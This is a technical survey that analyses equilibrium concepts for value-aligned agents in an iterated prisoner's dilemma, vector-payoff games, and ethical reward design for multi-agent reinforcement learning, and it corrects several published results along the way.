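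Tit-for-tat combined with constant defection, which Montes and Sierra report as an equilibrium for two gain-seekers, does not meet the definition. If A plays tit-for-tat, then after the first round it cooperates with the same probability *q* as B, so B earns 3 + 6*q* − 3*q* = 3 + 3*q* per round. Including the first round, B's total over ten rounds is 33 + 24*q*. B therefore does best by always cooperating, which raises its average from 3.30 to 5.70. Montes and Sierra also note that B's gain score rises steadily with its cooperation when A plays tit-for-tat, which is enough to rule the combination out.

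The oversight arises because tit-for-tat and "mostly defect" lead to identical play when B always defects, so A has no reason to switch from one to the other. But the definition also requires B's strategy to be a best reply to A's, and the two rules respond differently if B starts to cooperate. Against "mostly defect", B's average drops from 3.30 to 3.00 if it always cooperates, and cooperating with an intermediate probability is also worse for B than always defecting, so "mostly defect" and "always defect" together form an equilibrium.

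The same combination of tit-for-tat and constant defection fails when B's value is equality. The gap between the agents' holdings is always 9 times the difference in how often they have cooperated. Under tit-for-tat, A repeats B's moves one round late, so the gap is either 0 or 9. The opening toss makes each equally likely in every round, so the expected gap is 4.5 whatever *q* is. B's cooperation still raises the equality score from 0.65 to 0.74, because it makes both agents richer and the Gini index divides the gap by total wealth.

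This also explains most of why valuing equality seems to encourage cooperation. In this family, A's opening toss creates a wealth gap half the time, and cooperation makes that gap smaller as a share of what the agents own. If equality were measured by the absolute size of the gap, B would have no reason to prefer cooperation against tit-for-tat.

"Mostly cooperate" combined with constant cooperation fails when B seeks gain. B averages 5.70 if it always cooperates, 6.00 if it always defects, and about 7.1 if it cooperates with probability of about 0.29. Occasional cooperation is enough to make A cooperate permanently, and B can then exploit A for most of the remaining rounds.

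The reported results also omit an equilibrium in which A plays "mostly defect" and B always defects, which satisfies the definition for all four pairs of values. When B always defects, A cannot improve on "mostly defect" for either value, since tit-for-tat does equally well and "mostly cooperate" does worse. A gain-seeking B has no reason to change, as shown above, and neither does an equality-seeking B. If A's toss came up "cooperate", B is 9 ahead and could close the gap by cooperating once, but if the toss came up "defect", the same move would open a gap of 9. B's fixed probability cannot depend on the toss, so cooperating does not help on average.

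| A's value | B's value | Combinations that satisfy the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate, with B always cooperating; mostly defect, with B always defecting |
| Gain | Gain | Mostly defect, with B always defecting |
| Gain | Equality | Mostly defect, with B always defecting |
| Equality | Gain | Tit-for-tat, with B always cooperating; mostly defect, with B always defecting |

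A's value only partly decides the outcome. A cooperative equilibrium exists if and only if A holds equality, but mutual defection after the first round is always an equilibrium. By either value, both agents do worse in that equilibrium than under tit-for-tat with constant cooperation. An equilibrium for equality is therefore not necessarily the most equal result available, even within this small family of strategies.

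### Allowing every strategy

The experiment does not let B react to what A has done or treat the last round differently from the first. If B could do both, none of the combinations in the last table would remain an equilibrium.

In the cooperative result where A holds equality and plays tit-for-tat while B seeks gain, B expects a total of 57 if it cooperates in all ten rounds. If it defects only in the tenth, it gets 9 instead of 6 in that round, for a total of 60. A's rule deters defection by defecting in the next round, so it can't deter defection in the last one.

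"Mostly defect" paired with constant defection is also not an equilibrium when B seeks gain. B can cooperate in the first round and see the result of A's toss. If A cooperated, B keeps cooperating until the last round, when it defects, and gets 63. If A defected, B defects from then on and gets 27. The average is 45, compared with the 33 that B expects from constant defection.

An equality-seeking B can use its new freedom to correct the effect of the toss. Suppose A plays "mostly defect" and cooperates in the first round while B defects. B then cooperates once in the second round, and both have 9. Similar corrections work against A's other two rules. This leaves only the first round to chance and raises the average equality score to 0.9, compared with 0.74 or 0.65 in the combinations above.

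Suppose A can also choose any strategy, rather than having to open with a coin toss. If both agents value equality, they are in equilibrium whenever both follow the same fixed sequence of ten moves, because their holdings stay equal after every round and both score 1, the highest possible score. There are 1,024 such sequences, and constant cooperation is only one of them, so equality does not favour cooperation over defection here.

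If A holds equality and B seeks gain, both defect in every round in equilibrium, at least when they use deterministic strategies. A can work out what B will do and match it in every round, so in equilibrium the two always make the same choice. If they cooperated in any rounds, B could defect in the last of those rounds and in every later one. It would gain 3 immediately and get at least 3 in each later round, no less than it would have received otherwise. B would therefore have a reason to change its strategy, so an equilibrium cannot include mutual cooperation. This argument requires B to know when the game will end.

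Two gain-seekers also end up always defecting, since whichever of them cooperates last would do better to defect. The experiment's most robust results are therefore those for fixed probabilities with at least one gain-seeker. Constant mutual defection is still an equilibrium there when the agents may use any strategy, and it is still worse for both gain-seekers than constant cooperation. The more encouraging results, in which a conditional rule leads to cooperation, depend on the restrictions placed on B's strategies.

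### Later work by the same group

The group's later work makes little use of the alignment equilibrium. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023) focuses on norms, which count as aligned with a value if the outcomes they encourage meet the goals that express that value. A program in the thesis turns a description of an interaction and its rules into a game, and standard game theory then predicts how likely each outcome is. The thesis applies the value afterwards, to measure how desirable those outcomes are, so the agents can pursue something other than what the evaluator cares about.

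Montes also has agents judge a proposed norm by the values they believe another agent holds. She intends this for negotiations in which agents may settle on norms that are not the best by anyone's values. To negotiate, an agent has to know what others would accept, whereas in an alignment equilibrium it only has to take their strategies as given.

In the keynote lecture *Machines that now what matters*, Sierra (2025) argues for working through norms because nobody can guarantee how a fully autonomous system will behave. He proposes that communities punish unacceptable behaviour and use incentives to encourage what they want. His method searches for the norms that yield the highest alignment score, then examines how much each norm contributes and whether the values are compatible. It has no step for checking whether an agent could raise its own alignment score by changing its strategy.

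## The view that several values should be kept apart

An alignment score measures one value at a time. An agent that cares about both its own gain and equality has two scores, and finding its best reply requires a way to compare them. The usual method is scalarisation, which combines the scores into one number, most often by weighting and adding them. The alternative is to keep the scores separate in a vector, a list with one number per value.

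### Why there may be no exchange rate

Weights act as an exchange rate, since they fix how much extra equality makes up for a given loss of gain. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1956), in the RAND Corporation memorandum *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, worked out how to do without an exchange rate in games that pay out different things, such as men, ships and money, whose relative values nobody can ascertain. Shapley and Rigby (1959), in *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*, trace the problem to Rigby's operations research group, which had to analyse a combat situation that depended on moving forces and on stopping them from moving.

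*Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (Bade, 2005) models firms that aim at both profits and sales. Such a firm may be unable to rank two plans if one brings more profit and the other more sales. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) describes traffic signals at two neighbouring intersections, each of which has to balance the number of cars it lets through against fairness between its queues. The right balance differs between rush hour and the rest of the day, so the engineers may not know how much weight to give each goal when they train the controllers.

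The firm and the traffic signals lack weights for different reasons. A right exchange rate for rush hour may well exist, but the engineers have yet to learn it. The firm may have no exchange rate at all, in which case its preferences are incomplete. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If A were indifferent between mutual cooperation and defecting alone, a slight improvement to either option would settle the choice, but if A cannot compare them, the same improvement leaves it undecided.

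A player can also be an organisation whose members disagree. Roemer (2005), in *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations*, gives Shapley's concept an organisational interpretation and relates it to another in which each player can be seen as running a bargaining game among internal factions. One faction might want gain and another equality.

### Dominance and the Pareto equilibrium

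One vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. A Pareto equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent, by changing its strategy alone, can reach a vector that dominates its present one. With **v**ᵢ for agent *i*'s vector of expected scores, the condition is that

no agent *i* has an alternative *s*ᵢ for which **v**ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ\*) dominates **v**ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ\*).

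This concept reduces to Nash equilibrium when every agent has only one value, and to Pareto optimality, with values in place of people, when there is only one agent. Lin and colleagues call it a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, and Shapley called it a strong equilibrium point. His weak equilibrium point requires only that no agent can make a change that improves all of its values at once, so every strong equilibrium point is also a weak one.

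Shapley stated his definitions for two players with directly opposed interests, where one wants every component to rise and the other wants every component to fall. He added that a similar result holds for other games, in which the two players' vectors need not have the same components. A could then care about gain and equality while B cares about gain and safety. But he found the arguments for this kind of solution "less compelling" in these other games, which include the example game.

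### Gain and equality in the example game

The table scores one round of the example game with Montes and Sierra's functions for gain and equality.

| Outcome | A's gain | B's gain | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| A defects alone | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B defects alone | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both defect | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1 |

Suppose both agents care about gain and equality but have no way to weigh one against the other. Mutual cooperation is then a Pareto equilibrium, because an agent that switches to defection raises its gain from 1/3 to 1 but lowers equality from 1 to −1. Mutual defection is also a Pareto equilibrium, because an agent that switches to cooperation does worse on both values. If only one agent defects, the outcome is not a Pareto equilibrium, because the exploited agent can improve on both values by defecting too.

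Adding equality makes mutual cooperation stable without anyone having to decide how much equality matters. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation gives both agents more gain and just as much equality. A Pareto equilibrium can therefore fail to be Pareto optimal, just as a Nash equilibrium can.

Mixed strategies enlarge the set of Pareto equilibria. Let A cooperate with probability *p* and B with probability *q*. By the formulas given earlier, raising *p* always lowers A's expected gain score and raises the expected equality score only if *q* is above 1/2. If *q* is above 1/2, then, no value of *p* dominates another. Otherwise, *p* = 0 dominates every other value. The same holds for B with *p* and *q* swapped. The Pareto equilibria are therefore mutual defection and every pair in which both *p* and *q* are above 1/2, which is a quarter of all possible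 pairs.

Some of these equilibria score poorly on both values. If both agents cooperate with probability 0.6, each agent's expected gain score is about 0.07 and the equality score is 0.04, compared with 1/3 and 1 under mutual cooperation. This pair of strategies is still an equilibrium because an agent acting alone can raise one score only by lowering the other.

The weak equilibrium points also include the pairs in which one agent cooperates with probability exactly 1/2 and the other with probability at least 1/2. These pairs form two edges of the quarter. Shapley and Rigby remark that the distinction between strong and weak usually, but not always, concerns such boundaries.

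### What weights would add

Now let each agent put weight *w* on equality and 1 − *w* on gain. If B cooperates, A scores (1 − *w*)/3 + *w* by cooperating and (1 − *w*) − *w* by defecting. Cooperation is a best reply when

(1 − *w*)/3 + *w* ≥ 1 − 2*w*, that is, *w* ≥ 1/4.

Whatever the weight *w*, A does better by defecting if B defects. Mutual defection is therefore always a Nash equilibrium of the weighted game, and mutual cooperation is also one when *w* is at least 1/4. When *w* is between 1/4 and 2/5, A ranks the four outcomes in the same order as in Sen's assurance game.

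Shapley proved that the strong equilibrium points are exactly the Nash equilibria obtained from all possible choices of positive weights. Any such Nash equilibrium is a strong equilibrium point, because a change that dominates the present vector would raise any positively weighted sum. The converse holds because, when the other agents' strategies stay fixed, the vectors an agent can reach form a convex shape with flat sides, and every undominated point of such a shape has the highest weighted sum for some set of positive weights. In the example game, when B cooperates, the shape is the line segment from (1/3, 1) to (1, −1). With weights of 3/4 on gain and 1/4 on equality, every point on it has a weighted sum of 1/2. Lin and colleagues extend the theorem to games with many steps, in which each action can change the situation the agents face next.

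Finding all the equilibria requires allowing the agents to have different weights, as Shapley noted. For example, at the equilibrium *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.75, A is willing to mix its actions only if its weight on equality is 1/(6*q* − 2), or 0.4. The same formula with *p* in place of *q* gives B a weight of 0.625. A search that always gave both agents the same weight would miss this equilibrium, even if it tried every weight.

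The threshold of 1/4 depends on how the designer scales the scores. With the other Gini formula, 1 − 2·GI, lone defection scores 0 on equality instead of −1, and the threshold rises to 2/5. The Pareto equilibria stay the same, because shifting or stretching a score does not affect dominance. This is a good reason to keep values apart when their scales are arbitrary.

Keeping the values apart makes predictions weaker. An observer who knows only that A and B care about both values can rule out lone defection but cannot tell whether they will cooperate. An observer who knows that both have a weight of 0.1 can predict mutual defection. If weights exist but nobody has measured them, the Pareto equilibria are a list of candidates, some of which the agents would abandon. If the agents have no exchange rate between the values, the list needs no narrowing, because neither agent has a reason by its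 own values to leave any outcome on it.

### Incomplete preferences and coin tosses

Bade generalises Shapley's theorem to any incomplete preferences. Completing an agent's preferences means adding a ranking wherever the agent has none, without reversing any it already has. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the original game exactly when it is an equilibrium of at least one game with completed preferences. Weighted sums are enough to find these equilibria if a vector of concave functions, which have diminishing returns, can represent the preferences.

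Weighted sums can miss equilibria when agents cannot mix their actions. *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences* (Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho, 2025) gives an example in which a player's three options yield (4, 4), (3, 6) and (6, 3). None of these vectors dominates another, so the player has no reason to leave (4, 4). But no weights would make the player choose (4, 4), because the first weight would have to be at least twice the second and at most half of it.

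If the player can toss a coin to choose between (3, 6) and (6, 3), its average outcome is (4.5, 4.5), which dominates (4, 4), so (4, 4) is no longer an equilibrium. This cannot happen with ordinary payoffs, where a pure equilibrium is still an equilibrium when players can also mix. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues consider this a weakness of mixed strategies in vector games. They restore the equilibrium with a function that compares each option with the present outcome. The simplest version scores each move by its worst change on any value. Both alternatives to (4, 4) then score −1, since each lowers one of the values by 1.

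Whether (4, 4) should count as an equilibrium depends on the values. If the numbers are two kinds of income that build up over many rounds, the coin is better. If the first number measures safety on a single trip, an average of 4.5 does not help a traveller who gets 3.

### Utility before or after averaging

Several researchers describe outcomes as vectors but assume that each agent has a utility function, not necessarily a weighted sum, that turns each vector into a single number. Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* that this assumption is reasonable because an agent must eventually be able to select one of its options. But an agent with incomplete preferences can also select an option without ranking it above the rest.

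The utility an agent assigns to a gamble over several values can depend on whether it applies its utility function before or after averaging the outcomes. Suppose a fair coin decides between (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the agent's utility is *v*₁ × *v*₂, so that it wants both values served together. If the agent applies the function first, each outcome has a utility of 0, and so does the coin toss. If it averages first, it gets the vector (2, 2), which has a utility of 4. The literature calls the average of the utilities "expected scalarised returns" and the utility of the average "scalarised expected returns". Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* that the two are equal when the function is a weighted sum.

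Rădulescu and colleagues recommend applying the utility function before averaging if the user cares about a single play, and after averaging if the user cares about the average of many plays. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two people who share a small gym. An amateur judges each workout separately and always runs, while an athlete wants a balance of fitness and strength over time. Running gives the athlete (4, 1) and lifting gives (1, 4), each with a product of 4. Doing each half of the time gives an average of (2.5, 2.5), with a product of 6.25. The athlete's best reply is therefore to choose between them at random, which would not benefit someone who judged each session separately.

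The same distinction can guide the choice for other values. Safety and promise-keeping call for calculating utility before averaging, because a good record does not undo an accident or a broken promise. An even split of household chores calls for averaging first, because the split is still even if one person washes up alone on Monday and the other does it on Tuesday. Equality of wealth may call for either order, depending on whether it has to hold at every moment or over a lifetime.

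Applying utility before or after averaging can change the equilibria when agents have a minimum standard. Rădulescu and colleagues mention utility functions for agents that need to reach a threshold on one objective. In the example game, let A's utility be its wealth if equality scores at least 0, and nothing otherwise, and let B cooperate. If utility is applied before averaging, cooperation gives A a utility of 6 and defection gives it 0, so A always cooperates. If utility is applied after averaging, A can cooperate half of the time, which gives it an average wealth of 7.5 and an average equality score of exactly 0. This meets the threshold, although B gets nothing in half of the plays. If both agents have this utility function, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium before averaging but not after.

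Montes and Sierra apply their equality formula to each state and then average the results. If they instead applied it to the agents' average wealth in a single round, every pair of equal cooperation probabilities would be an equilibrium for equality. Under their definition, this is true only in the limit as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Their calculation measures whether the agents' results are equal, while the alternative measures whether their prospects are equal. For example, two agents that both cooperate with probability 1/2 have the same average wealth, but in half of the plays one gets 9 and the other gets 0.

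### How far the equilibria overlap

Ropke and colleagues prove that calculating utility before averaging the payoffs and calculating it afterward need not have any equilibrium in common. In their example, both agents receive (1, 0) if both choose action X, (0, 1) if they choose differently, and (−10, 0) if both choose Y. Each agent's utility is a tenth of the first component plus the product of the two, with negative numbers counted as 0 in the product. If utility is calculated before averaging, the only equilibrium is for both to choose X, which gives each a utility of 0.1. If it is calculated after averaging, either agent would gain by deviating from that equilibrium. When one always chooses X, the other does best to choose X with probability 11/20, which gives both an average payoff of (0.55, 0.45) and a utility of 0.3025. This is an equilibrium, as is the same arrangement with the roles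 reversed.

The results for pure strategies are more favourable. If each combination of actions has a deterministic result, any pure equilibrium found by applying the utility functions after averaging is also an equilibrium when they are applied before averaging, whatever the utility functions. The converse holds if all the utility functions are quasiconvex, which means that a blend of two vectors is never better than the better of the two. An agent with such a function gains nothing by mixing actions, so the two sets of pure equilibria are the same, and an ordinary algorithm for games with single-number payoffs can find them all.

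Weighted sums are quasiconvex, but the product is not, since the blend (2, 2) scores higher than both (4, 0) and (0, 4). The result for quasiconvex functions therefore leaves out many agents that want their values in balance, as Montes and Sierra intended when they multiplied the scores for equality and fairness. For these agents, the modeller has to decide whether to average the values before or after applying the utility function. If the averaging comes first and the utility functions are not weighted sums, there may be no equilibrium.

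Averaging also lets agents benefit from agreeing to alternate between outcomes over time. In a game from the work on preference communication, two agents each receive (10, 2) if both choose X, (2, 10) if both choose Y, and (0, 0) if they choose differently. Each agent's utility is the product of its two average payoffs. If both always choose X, each has a utility of 20. If they switch together between X and Y, the average is (6, 6) and the utility is 36. Neither agent can gain by leaving this cycle, so Ropke and colleagues call it a cyclic Nash equilibrium. The agents have to coordinate, because if each tossed its own coin every round, the average would be (3, 3) and the utility only 9.

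### The objection that too much counts as an equilibrium

A definition that counts a quarter of all strategy pairs in such a small game as equilibria may seem to explain very little. According to a review of *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (2005), Bade observes that there are many equilibria because improvements are harder to find. Refinements, which are extra conditions that discard implausible equilibria, would help, but she suggests that this direction is less promising than one would hope.

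Shapley and Rigby reply that large equilibrium sets can still be useful because they "limit the domain" over which anyone has to compare weights. The example game supports them. Mutual cooperation is stable in the weighted game exactly when each agent's weight on equality is at least 1/4, and checking this is much easier than measuring the weight exactly. Lone defection is ruled out whatever the weights are.

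In Lin and colleagues' method, the agents first explore the game without any information about preferences. The method then computes a Nash equilibrium of the learned game for whatever weights a user supplies. With enough exploration, each result is with high probability close to a weak equilibrium point, even if the user chose the weights after seeing the data. Lin and colleagues also measure how far a set of strategies is from being a weak equilibrium point, using the largest amount by which any agent could improve all of its values at once. For lone defection in the example game, this amount is 2/3, because the exploited agent could raise its gain by 2/3 and equality by 2. The measure is zero for every Pareto equilibrium, so it can't be used to choose among them.

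Another approach is to design the weights. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the goal as finding weights for the agents and an equilibrium under those weights that together maximise a team objective. If the objective in the example game is total wealth, the solution is mutual cooperation with both weights at 1/4 or more. This narrows the choice to one outcome, but the weights are chosen to maximise the team objective and may not reflect what either agent values. They also do not guarantee the outcome, because mutual defection is an equilibrium under the same weights.

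Agents may know their own utility functions but not each other's. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (2025) describes the usual solution for such cases as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent maximizes its expected utility given its beliefs about the others. In the example game, if A gives equality a weight of 1/2, cooperating is its best choice only if it thinks B will cooperate with a probability of at least 2/3. Predicting what A will do therefore requires knowing both its weight and its beliefs about B.

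*Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Qian and colleagues, 2026) generalises Nash equilibrium to players who can only rank their actions in a given context. This spares the modeller the difficult task of eliciting utilities and suits an agent that knows which action it prefers but not by how much. It is less useful for an agent with incomplete preferences. In the example game, A would have to rank cooperation against defection when B cooperates, which A cannot do without an exchange rate between gain and equality.

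## The view that moral values should come before private goals

An agent with incomplete preferences has no rate at which to trade one value for another. Someone who puts morality first takes the firmer position that no private gain makes up for a moral failing. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) builds this priority into the definition of an equilibrium and describes how to design settings in which agents that simply maximise rewards will respect it. In reinforcement learning, programs learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and researchers call a strategy a policy.

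### Ethical and best-ethical equilibria

Each agent in the model receives two rewards. The individual reward measures progress towards the agent's private goal. The ethical reward is negative if the agent breaks a moral requirement and positive if it does something praiseworthy. It depends only on the state and the agent's own action, and it treats all agents alike.

An agent's strategy is ethical, given what the others do, if no other strategy would bring it fewer penalties or more rewards for praiseworthy actions. If every agent's strategy is ethical, the agents are at an ethical equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium computed on the ethical rewards alone, so it resembles an alignment equilibrium with a different score. In a best-ethical equilibrium, each agent's strategy must also earn at least as much individual reward as any other ethical strategy the agent could choose. This ordering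 is lexicographic, meaning that individual reward matters only when choosing between equally ethical strategies.

Suppose the payoffs in the example game are the individual rewards, and each agent also receives an ethical reward of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Mutual cooperation is then the only ethical equilibrium. It is also the only best-ethical equilibrium, because cooperating is each agent's only ethical strategy.

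Private goals matter when the ethical reward leaves agents a choice. Suppose two agents play two rounds, fix their moves in advance and earn the ethical reward only for their first cooperation. If both cooperate twice, they are at an ethical equilibrium and get 12 each. But either could defect once, keep its ethical reward and get 15. In a best-ethical equilibrium, each agent therefore cooperates exactly once, and both end up with 9. A best-ethical equilibrium can thus be worse for everyone than another ethical equilibrium, because "best" describes each agent's reply to the others.

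### Replacing the ordering with a weight

Some learning algorithms can follow a lexicographic ordering directly. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried one and found that agents behaved ethically if they put the ethical reward first, but not if they put the individual reward first. A designer who does not control how other people's agents learn cannot count on the right choice. The researchers therefore change the environment by paying each agent a single reward:

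individual reward + *w* × ethical reward.

The number *w* is the ethical weight. In the example game, it changes A's rewards as follows.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 6 + *w* | *w* |
| A defects | 9 | 3 |

Whatever B does, A gains *w* − 3 by cooperating instead of defecting, so any weight above 3 makes cooperation strictly dominant. At exactly 3, both agents are indifferent and every pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. In the standard theory, the same threshold applies to the payoff lost by breaking a promise, and a fine of more than 3 for defecting would have the same effect.

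Weighted sums normally allow trade-offs, but a large enough weight on the ethical objective can reproduce a strict priority if the agent has a finite number of deterministic strategies. There is then a largest private gain from acting unethically and a smallest ethical loss, so some weight makes every such loss outweigh every such gain. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) proves this for a single agent, provided at least one ethical policy exists.

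The weight of 4 suits this one game and does not measure how important morality is. If a lone defector got 15 instead of 9, defecting against a cooperator would bring a private gain of 9, and a weight of 4 would no longer be enough to prevent it. An agent that put ethics first would cooperate in both games without any change to the weight.

### Computing the weight

The method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which they call an ethical embedding process, has three steps.

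1. Compute a reference policy, the set of strategies that the agents should learn. For each agent, the designer gives the others arbitrary strategies and computes that agent's best-ethical reply. Putting the replies together gives the reference policy. This works only if each agent's reply is the same whatever the others do.
2. Find the smallest ethical weight that makes the reference policy a Nash equilibrium. The designer now lets the other agents follow the reference policy and calculates the weight at which the remaining agent's ethical strategy catches up with its alternatives. The largest weight that any agent needs becomes the weight for all of them.
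3. Build the new environment, in which each agent receives the single weighted reward.

In the example game, the first step gives mutual cooperation. In the second step, an agent facing a cooperator compares 6 + *w* with 9. These are equal when the weight *w* is 3, so the designer needs to set it only slightly higher.

Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, in *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, work through a slightly richer case. Two agents walk to their destinations, and garbage may block the way of either one. An agent can throw the garbage at the other agent, push it aside or take the trouble to put it in a bin. For the left-hand agent, using the bin yields an individual return of −0.59 and an ethical return of 2.4, while pushing the garbage aside yields 0.59 and 0. The two strategies are equally good when

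−0.59 + 2.4*w* = 0.59,

which gives a weight of about 0.49. The right-hand agent has a shorter walk and gives up more by stopping, so it needs a weight of 0.7. With a common weight of 0.71, both agents learned to use the bin, at a cost of about 6% of their individual rewards.

### What the theorem assumes

The 2023 theorem applies to games with finitely many states and actions that have what Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, whatever the other agents do, each agent's strategy does at least as well as any other on both parts of the ethical reward and earns at least as much individual reward as any other ethical strategy. Under the theorem, some positive weight makes this equilibrium dominant in the single-reward game.

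These assumptions suit values that an agent can satisfy through its own conduct. In the example game, A earns the ethical reward by cooperating, whatever B does. The theorem does not apply to equality of wealth, because A's best choice for promoting it depends on what B does. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave for future work how to test whether a given game meets their assumptions. A separate difficulty is that some games have no ethical equilibrium.

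The algorithm calculates each agent's weight on the assumption that the others already behave ethically, so it also requires the reference policy to become dominant at the same weight at which it becomes a Nash equilibrium. This holds in the example game, where defecting brings a private gain of 3 whether the other agent cooperates or defects. If mutual defection gave each agent 5 instead of 3, the gain from defecting would still be 3 against a cooperator but would rise to 5 against a defector. The algorithm would still return a weight of 3, although cooperation would become dominant only at 5. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues expect the condition to hold when a few agents can fulfil the ethical objective for everyone, as when one passer-by saves a drowning child.

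### The Ethical Gathering Game

The main experiment uses a 3-by-4 grid in which three cells grow apples. Two agents each need 10 apples to survive, and if both step on the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. Either agent can put apples into a shared donation box or take them out.

An agent's individual reward is −1 for each step on which it has too few apples to survive, +1 for each apple it gathers and −1 for each apple it donates. Its ethical reward, which represents the value of beneficence, is +0.7 for donating when it has more than enough apples and the box has room, and −1 for trying to take from the box when it already has enough. Donating a surplus apple therefore gives an immediate reward of 0.7*w* − 1, where *w* is the weight on the ethical reward. This is positive only if *w* is above about 1.43.

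Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues computed weights of 2.2, 2.6 and 1.9 for boxes that hold 1, 5 and 15 apples. With the 5-apple box, the less efficient agent needed 2.6 and the other only 1.6, but they gave both agents the higher weight because they considered unequal incentives unfair. The agents then learned independently for 60,000 episodes. The table gives averages from 50 test runs of 400 steps each. The Gini figures use a version of the index that equals 1, instead of ½, when one of two agents holds everything.

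| Environment | Less efficient agent's apples | More efficient agent's apples | Apples in box | Runs in which both survive | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box for 1 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box for 5 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box for 15 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The ethical reward helps the less efficient agent survive. The more efficient agent first secures 10 apples for itself and then donates to the box. The less efficient agent takes from the box until it has enough, and donates too once it has a surplus.

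The falling Gini index is less impressive than it looks. The total number of apples is about the same in every environment, but with the largest box almost 15 are left unused at the end. Everyone survives with either the smallest or the largest box, but both agents end up with fewer apples with the largest. Agents receive the ethical reward for donating as long as the box has room, whether or not anyone still needs the apples.

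### A larger game without the guarantee

The exact method requires agents that observe the whole environment and an algorithm that reliably finds best replies, neither of which is realistic in large settings. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) therefore develops an approximate version and tests it with five agents on a map of 16 by 32 cells. Each agent sees only 9 by 9 cells and needs 15 apples, and the box holds 10. Two agents gather efficiently, while the other three often lose the apples they try to pick up.

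The agents learn by independent PPO, a method in which each trains its own neural networks and makes gradual changes to its policy. To obtain a reference policy, the researchers train the agents with a deliberately large weight of 10. They then train them with a weight of 0 and calculate, for each agent, the weight at which the two outcomes would be equally good:

*w* = (individual return at weight 0 − individual return at weight 10) / (ethical return at weight 10 − ethical return at weight 0).

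They add a small margin to the largest result and train the agents again. If the new policy matches the reference policy, the search ends. The table shows each agent's individual return, followed by its ethical return.

| Agent | Weight 10 | Weight 0 | Weight 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, inefficient | −319.85, 0.47 | −498.88, 0.00 | −294.13, 0.53 |
| 2, inefficient | −335.38, 0.00 | −499.51, 0.00 | −323.51, 0.00 |
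| 3, efficient | −137.98, 20.92 | −92.82, −0.53 | −124.56, 20.93 |
| 4, inefficient | −265.34, 0.00 | −498.55, 0.00 | −261.98, 0.00 |
| 5, efficient | −164.65, 15.33 | −125.33, −0.28 | −138.02, 15.95 |

Agent 5 needs the largest weight, about 2.52 (39.32 divided by 15.61). Agent 3 needs about 2.11, and the inefficient agents already do better in the reference outcome. This supports the weight of 2.6 that Mayoral-Macau and colleagues used. Their paper also illustrates the method with a crossing point of 1.59, but that number does not follow from the returns printed beside it. The reference policy and the zero-weight policy in that illustration cross at about 4.07.

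With a weight of 2.6, all five agents survived in every test run, whereas at weight 0 they did not all survive in any run. They committed no unethical actions in 1,000 simulations of 500 steps. Only actions with a negative ethical reward count as unethical, so an agent that never donated could also have a count of zero. The ethical returns of the two efficient agents are better evidence that they learned to give. Every agent also had a higher individual return than at weight 10, which supports the researchers' preference for a small weight.

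The larger scale comes without the theoretical guarantee. Independent PPO may settle on policies that are not in equilibrium, so Mayoral-Macau and colleagues can show only that their agents behaved well in the tests. The crossing formula does not check for a Nash equilibrium either, because it compares two outcomes for the whole group and leaves out what one agent would gain by changing its policy alone. In the example game, it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and gives (3 − 6)/(1 − 0) = −3, although the required weight is 3. The algorithm would then have to raise the weight from 0 by a small margin after each training run until the agents started to cooperate.

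In *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues replace the formula with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible weights. They again use five agents, but each now needs 40 apples. With two efficient agents, the search gave a weight of 2.5, and all agents survived in 100% of the runs, compared with 10% without ethical rewards. With four efficient agents, the weight was about 1.72, and all agents survived in 98% of the runs, compared with 66% without ethical rewards.

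Their search accepts a weight if the agents' combined ethical return is close enough to the reference policy's, so one agent's gain can offset another's loss. With four efficient agents, the combined return hardly changed between the reference policy and the final one, but the inefficient agent's ethical return fell from 0.83 to 0 and its individual return fell from −7.93 to −18.10.

### One value and a hand-written reward

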